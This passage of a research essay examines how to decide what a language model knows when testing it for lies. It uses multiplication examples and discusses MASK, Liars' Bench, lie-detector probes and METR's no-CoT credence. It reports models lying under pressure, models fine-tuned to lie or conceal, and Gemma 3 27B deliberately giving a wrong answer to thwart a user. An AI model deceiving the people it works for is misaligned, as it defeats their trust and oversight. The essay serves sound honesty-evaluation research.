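The 20 percent is invented. The last assumption ignores the possibility that the model knowingly gives a wrong number without knowing the right one.

The model then tells about 90 lies. A researcher who treats its reasoned answers as its beliefs will flag as a lie every wrong answer to the 906 problems it can solve with reasoning. Of the 544 flagged answers, about 90 (17 percent) are lies and 454 are honest mistakes. The researcher would report that the model lies on about 60 percent of the problems whose answers it knows, when the true figure is 20 percent.

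A different lying rate doesn't rescue the test. If the model lies on a fraction $\ell$ of the problems it can solve directly, the share of flagged answers that are real lies is

$$\frac{452\,\ell}{452\,\ell + 454}$$

If the model lies about 5 percent of the problems it can solve directly, about one flagged answer in twenty is a lie. Even if it lied about all of them, half of the flagged answers would still be honest mistakes.

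Assuming that reasoning never turns a right answer into a wrong one may make the mismatched test look better than it is. The model may solve as many as 94 of the 452 problems directly but get them wrong after reasoning. In that case, it would solve 548 problems only with reasoning, and just 12 percent or so of the flagged answers would be lies.

A mismatch does much less damage when a model rarely needs the reasoning. GPT-5.5 got 98.5 percent of four-digit products right without it, so a mismatch could add at most 15 false accusations per 1,000 products.

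### Four ways to label the same problems

Researchers could decide what the model knew in four ways. They could assume it knows every correct answer supplied by a solver, such as a calculator or an answer key. They could ask it the question without pressure and use its answer, either with reasoning first (the second way) or without (the third). Or they could let it work out the answer and then tempt it to report something else while the result is still in its context. The table applies these designs to the example.

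| Source of the knowledge label | Answers flagged as lies | Real lies among them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solver | 638 | 90 (14%) | Treats every mistake as a lie |
| Reasoned answers without pressure | 544 | 90 (17%) | Treats reasoning-dependent answers as already known |
| Matched direct answers | 90 | 90 (100%) | Lucky guesses and stable mistakes can slip in |
| The model's own working, still in view | Depends on how often it lies in this setting | Nearly all | Tests a different situation |

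Labels from a solver measure accuracy and depend on the answer key. Cooney and colleagues checked the key for a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects in Liars' Bench, a collection of model lies. In this set, an answer counted as a lie if the model had chosen the keyed answer under neutral wordings but a different one when the question sounded dangerous. The checker, a model that doesn't refuse such questions, disagreed with the key for 13 percent of the samples marked honest and 34 percent of those marked as lies. The checker makes mistakes too, but errors in the key could produce this difference, because a model's switch to the right answer would be marked as a lie.

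Matched direct answers are the best source of labels for judging whether direct answers are lies. In the example, they give exactly the right 90, but only because the example assumes the model's direct answers are perfectly consistent. They also leave 548 of the 1,000 problems without a known answer, so a researcher who wants many lies about arithmetic has to start with many more problems or easier ones.

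The fourth design avoids the question of whether the model knows the product by having it do the multiplication first. Suppose the model writes out the working, gets 30,429,567, and then learns that the company will reward it for approving an invoice for $30,419,567. If it reports that the total is correct, it contradicts a result it has just written, so there is little doubt about what it believed. The temptation has to come after the working because the model may otherwise avoid calculating the total or slant its reasoning. If the model makes a mistake in the working, it believes the number it wrote, and the label should be based on that number.

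However, the fourth design tests a different kind of lie. A model might lie when it can see the right answer but not when it has to answer at once, or the other way round. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found in *Think Before You Lie* that models are consistently more honest after they reason. They suggest that deceptive internal states are less stable than honest ones, so reasoning tends to push a model back towards honesty. The fourth design may therefore underestimate how often models lie when they answer directly. If so, mismatched labels could mislead us in two ways, because reasoning can change both what the model knows and how willing it is to say it.

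The fourth design can also favour some lie detectors. Cooney and colleagues trained models to reason openly about a hidden behaviour and then deny it, and kept only the replies whose reasoning showed the belief. A language model that read the reasoning was right 82 percent of the time, averaged over lies and honest replies, while the other detectors had medians of 50 to 65 percent. The researchers attribute part of this advantage to their selection, because the detector could read the same text that they had used to identify the belief. Deleting the working before the temptation wouldn't solve this, because the model might then no longer have the product.

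### Lucky guesses and stable mistakes

Matched direct answers are most error-prone on yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model can't tell whether 4,837 × 6,291 is greater than 30,429,560 and guesses at random each time. Out of 1,000 such questions, about 125 would pass a test that required three correct answers in a row, 31 would pass if it required five, and one would pass if it required ten. Under pressure, the model would get about half of the passing questions wrong by chance. With three repeats, the test would therefore mislabel about 62 guesses as lies.

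MASK asks a question three times, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* takes five samples, and Hollinsworth and colleagues keep a multiple-choice question only if the model picks the same letter all ten times. MASK requires the answers to agree but not to be correct, so a model that guessed at random between two answers would pass the three repeats one time in four. MASK's two indirect questions should catch many of these guesses.

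But models often don't guess at random. If "yes" is the right answer to half of the questions, a model that answers "yes" whenever it can't do the calculation will get that half right however many times they are repeated. One remedy is to reverse the question and ask whether the product is *less* than 30,429,560. A better one is to ask for the number itself, since a model that doesn't know the middle digits will rarely guess them all. For this reason, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replaced multiple-choice questions with ones whose answers are whole numbers.

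Asking for numbers doesn't prevent stable mistakes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions and sampled 15 answers to each. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the model's most likely answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent mistakes, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. On the science questions, a method that treats varying answers as a sign of error scored 0.88 on Llama 3.1 8B's inconsistent mistakes and 0.46 on its self-consistent ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

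Suppose a model always gives the wrong product, 30,429,557, when it is not under pressure. If the researchers keep only questions that the model gets right, they drop this one, which does no harm. Under MASK's definition, the wrong number counts as the model's belief, so the model would be lying if it gave the correct product under pressure. That label is correct if the model really believes the wrong number, but a model can repeat an answer without being sure of it. At low temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens less random, the model nearly always outputs the most probable digit, even if it gave that digit a probability of only 40 percent. Repeating the question at a temperature of zero therefore shows almost nothing about how sure the model is. Sampling at a normal temperature and varying the wording is a better test.

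A second model can help find such mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Disagreement between the two models shows that an answer is probably wrong, but it doesn't show that the first model knew it was wrong.

### What a detector learns from the wrong labels

Wrong labels also distort the scores of lie detectors. A perfect detector would flag the 90 lies in the example and nothing else, while a crude one would flag every wrong answer, whether or not the model was lying. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag.

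| Labels used to score the detectors | Perfect lie detector | Detector of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned answers | 58% | 100% |
| Matched direct answers, honest mistakes left out | 100% | 100% |
| Matched direct answers, honest mistakes included as honest | 100% | 70% |

If the labels come from reasoned answers, the perfect detector seems to miss 454 of 544 lies, and the crude one looks flawless. A researcher who trained a detector on these labels would reward it for finding mistakes. This is a realistic danger, because a model's activations often contain signs that its answer is wrong. Tan and colleagues trained probes that scored about 0.9 at finding inconsistent mistakes.

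In the middle row, matched labels are correct, but if researchers discard every problem the model can't solve directly, all the remaining wrong answers are lies and the two detectors do equally well. Researchers need the discarded problems as controls, because they supply wrong answers that aren't lies. Ideally, these honest mistakes should come from prompts with the same pressure as the lies, since otherwise a detector could learn to recognise the pressure. But under pressure a model may give a number it knows is wrong even on these problems, so researchers have to check for this, for instance by comparing its mistakes with those it makes without pressure.

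An experiment on a different subject shows how much such controls can reveal. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Of Llama 3.3 70B's 139 lies, 125 were denials of this kind, so just checking whether the reply denied knowledge could score 0.92. The researchers then looked only at replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these replies, their detectors, built by having the model play honest and deceptive characters, now did no better than random directions in Llama's activations.

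They also built a detector from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. It separated lies from identical honest replies clearly on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. The arithmetic equivalent would be to compare a wrong product, such as 30,429,657, from a model that knows the right one with the same wrong product from a model that doesn't.

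Detectors can pick up other things that usually accompany lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tried nine existing probes on sums with a formatting instruction. For example, the model had to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the researchers compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Eight of the probes scored below 0.5, most of them far below, so they generally treated the correct answer that broke the instruction as the false one. The ninth seemed to label true answers false and false answers true in general, since it scored 0 on another test.

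The fourth design may train a detector to detect contradictions in the text. If the working contains 30,429,567 and the reply contains 30,419,567, the detector only needs to compare the two numbers. It might then miss a lie that contradicts nothing in the text, or flag a model that honestly corrects its earlier mistake.

Some evidence suggests that training on contradictions can still be useful. One probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* was trained on replies that repeated or contradicted information in the prompt. The researchers tested it on Llama 3.3 70B playing characters such as a flat-earther, where the prompt described the character but didn't state the facts in question. It scored 0.90 at separating true replies from false ones, so it was doing more than comparing two pieces of text. But it did worst of all on the sums with brackets, at 0.03. Researchers using the fourth design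 should therefore include honest corrections among the controls and also test the detector on matched direct answers.

### Grading what the model knows

Some problems fall between known and unknown. A model may, for example, get 4,837 × 6,291 right in 70 out of 100 direct attempts. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* describes a way to grade such cases. METR gave models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers, and wanted to know which clues a model could understand without written reasoning. One clue gave the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR made 100 variations of each clue and had the model answer them directly. The share of correct answers estimates the probability that the model answers correctly without a chain of thought, which METR calls its no-CoT credence.

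METR called a clue trivial for a model if the credence was 99 percent or more, and classed it as requiring written reasoning if the credence was 1 percent or less. It also dropped clues that the model couldn't solve at least 95 percent of the time when it could reason. The clues classed as requiring reasoning therefore met a strict standard for having answers that depend on reasoning.

The same cut-offs would suit a test of honesty. Suppose the credence is $q$, and the model lies in a fraction $\ell$ of the attempts in which it has found the right answer. Then the share of its wrong answers that are lies is

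$$\frac{\ell q}{\ell q + (1 - q)}$$

If the lying rate is 20 percent, a wrong answer is a lie 95 percent of the time at a credence of 99 percent, but only 32 percent of the time at a credence of 70 percent. At a credence of 1 percent, almost every wrong answer is an honest mistake, so the problem is a good control. The case for dropping questions with credences in the middle is that their wrong answers are a mixture of lies and mistakes, and nobody can tell which is which.

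Even the upper cut-off isn't strict enough if lies are rare. If the model lies only 2 percent of the time, a third of its wrong answers at a credence of 99 percent are still honest mistakes. Verifying that a model meets the cut-off also takes many samples. A model that gets a product right 100 times out of 100 could easily have a true success rate of 97 percent, and it would take about 300 correct answers in a row to be fairly sure the rate is at least 99 percent. With an open model, researchers can avoid this repeated sampling by multiplying the probabilities it gives to the successive tokens of the correct answer.

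METR describes its measure as a very rough proxy, and applying it to products takes some care. METR averaged over 100 variations, so a credence of 50 percent could mean that the model always understands half of the variations and never understands the rest, whereas a test of honesty needs a credence for each product. The lower cut-off also makes no sense for yes-or-no questions, because a model that knows nothing is right half the time.

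Dropping the middle leaves only products that are very easy or practically impossible for the model, so a detector could learn to tell easy products from hard ones and seem to detect lies. Choosing known and unknown products with the same number of digits reduces this risk. A stronger control is to use the same product with two models, one that knows it and one that doesn't, though a detector trained on one model's activations won't usually work on another's.

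Researchers who only want to know how often a model lies can keep the questions in the middle. Suppose the model is wrong 30 percent of the time without pressure and 44 percent with it. If the prompts are well matched, the extra 14 points are an estimate of the effect of pressure, and no one has to decide which answers were lies. Training or scoring a lie detector requires a label for each answer, so the questions in the middle are much less useful for that.

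### Why the labels don't carry over

A knowledge label applies only to one model under one set of conditions. GLM-4.7 can compute far fewer four-digit products directly than Qwen3.5, so testing GLM-4.7 on the products labeled as known for Qwen3.5 would produce hundreds of false accusations of lying. The prompt can matter just as much. If a researcher established Qwen3.5's knowledge with solved examples in the prompt but tested its honesty without them, they could wrongly conclude that it lied about nearly everything.

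Labels also go out of date as models improve. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task, in human working time, models can do without written reasoning, and finds that this length doubles every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. This year's model may know a product that was a good control for last year's model, and a test that still labels a wrong answer to it as an honest mistake would then miss a lie.

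Fine-tuning is another reason to test again, even when the original model knew the answers. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open models trained to lie or conceal something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be contradicting. A model trained to give wrong answers to multiplication problems might still work out the right ones, or it might have learned to produce wrong numbers without working out the right ones. Researchers therefore have to test the trained model itself, for example by asking the questions in a form that the training didn't cover.

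The pressure on the model may need adjusting too. Smith and colleagues tried an early version of a test in which the user says that a correct answer will help to make a biological weapon and allows only a letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. An automatic check of the letter would count this as an attempt to deceive, even though the model made little attempt to do so.

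Separate labels make it harder to compare models. MASK's total includes items on which a model has no belief, so a model that knows less has fewer chances to lie. Llama 3.2 1B lied on 13 percent of all items and Llama 3.3 70B on 45 percent, but the smaller model's neutral answers were right 23 percent of the time, against 76 percent for the larger one. One of the researchers explained in an online discussion that Ren and colleagues kept these items in their main measure because dropping them would have meant testing each model on a different set. In a separate analysis without these items, larger models still tended to be less honest, but the tendency was weaker.

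With arithmetic, the two measures could rank models in opposite orders. Suppose that, out of 1,000 products, one model knows 900 directly and lies about 180 of them, while another knows 200 and lies about 80. The first model lies on more of the 1,000 products (18 percent against 8 percent), but on a smaller share of the products it knows (20 percent against 40 percent). A fairer comparison would use only the products that both models know directly, if there are enough of them.
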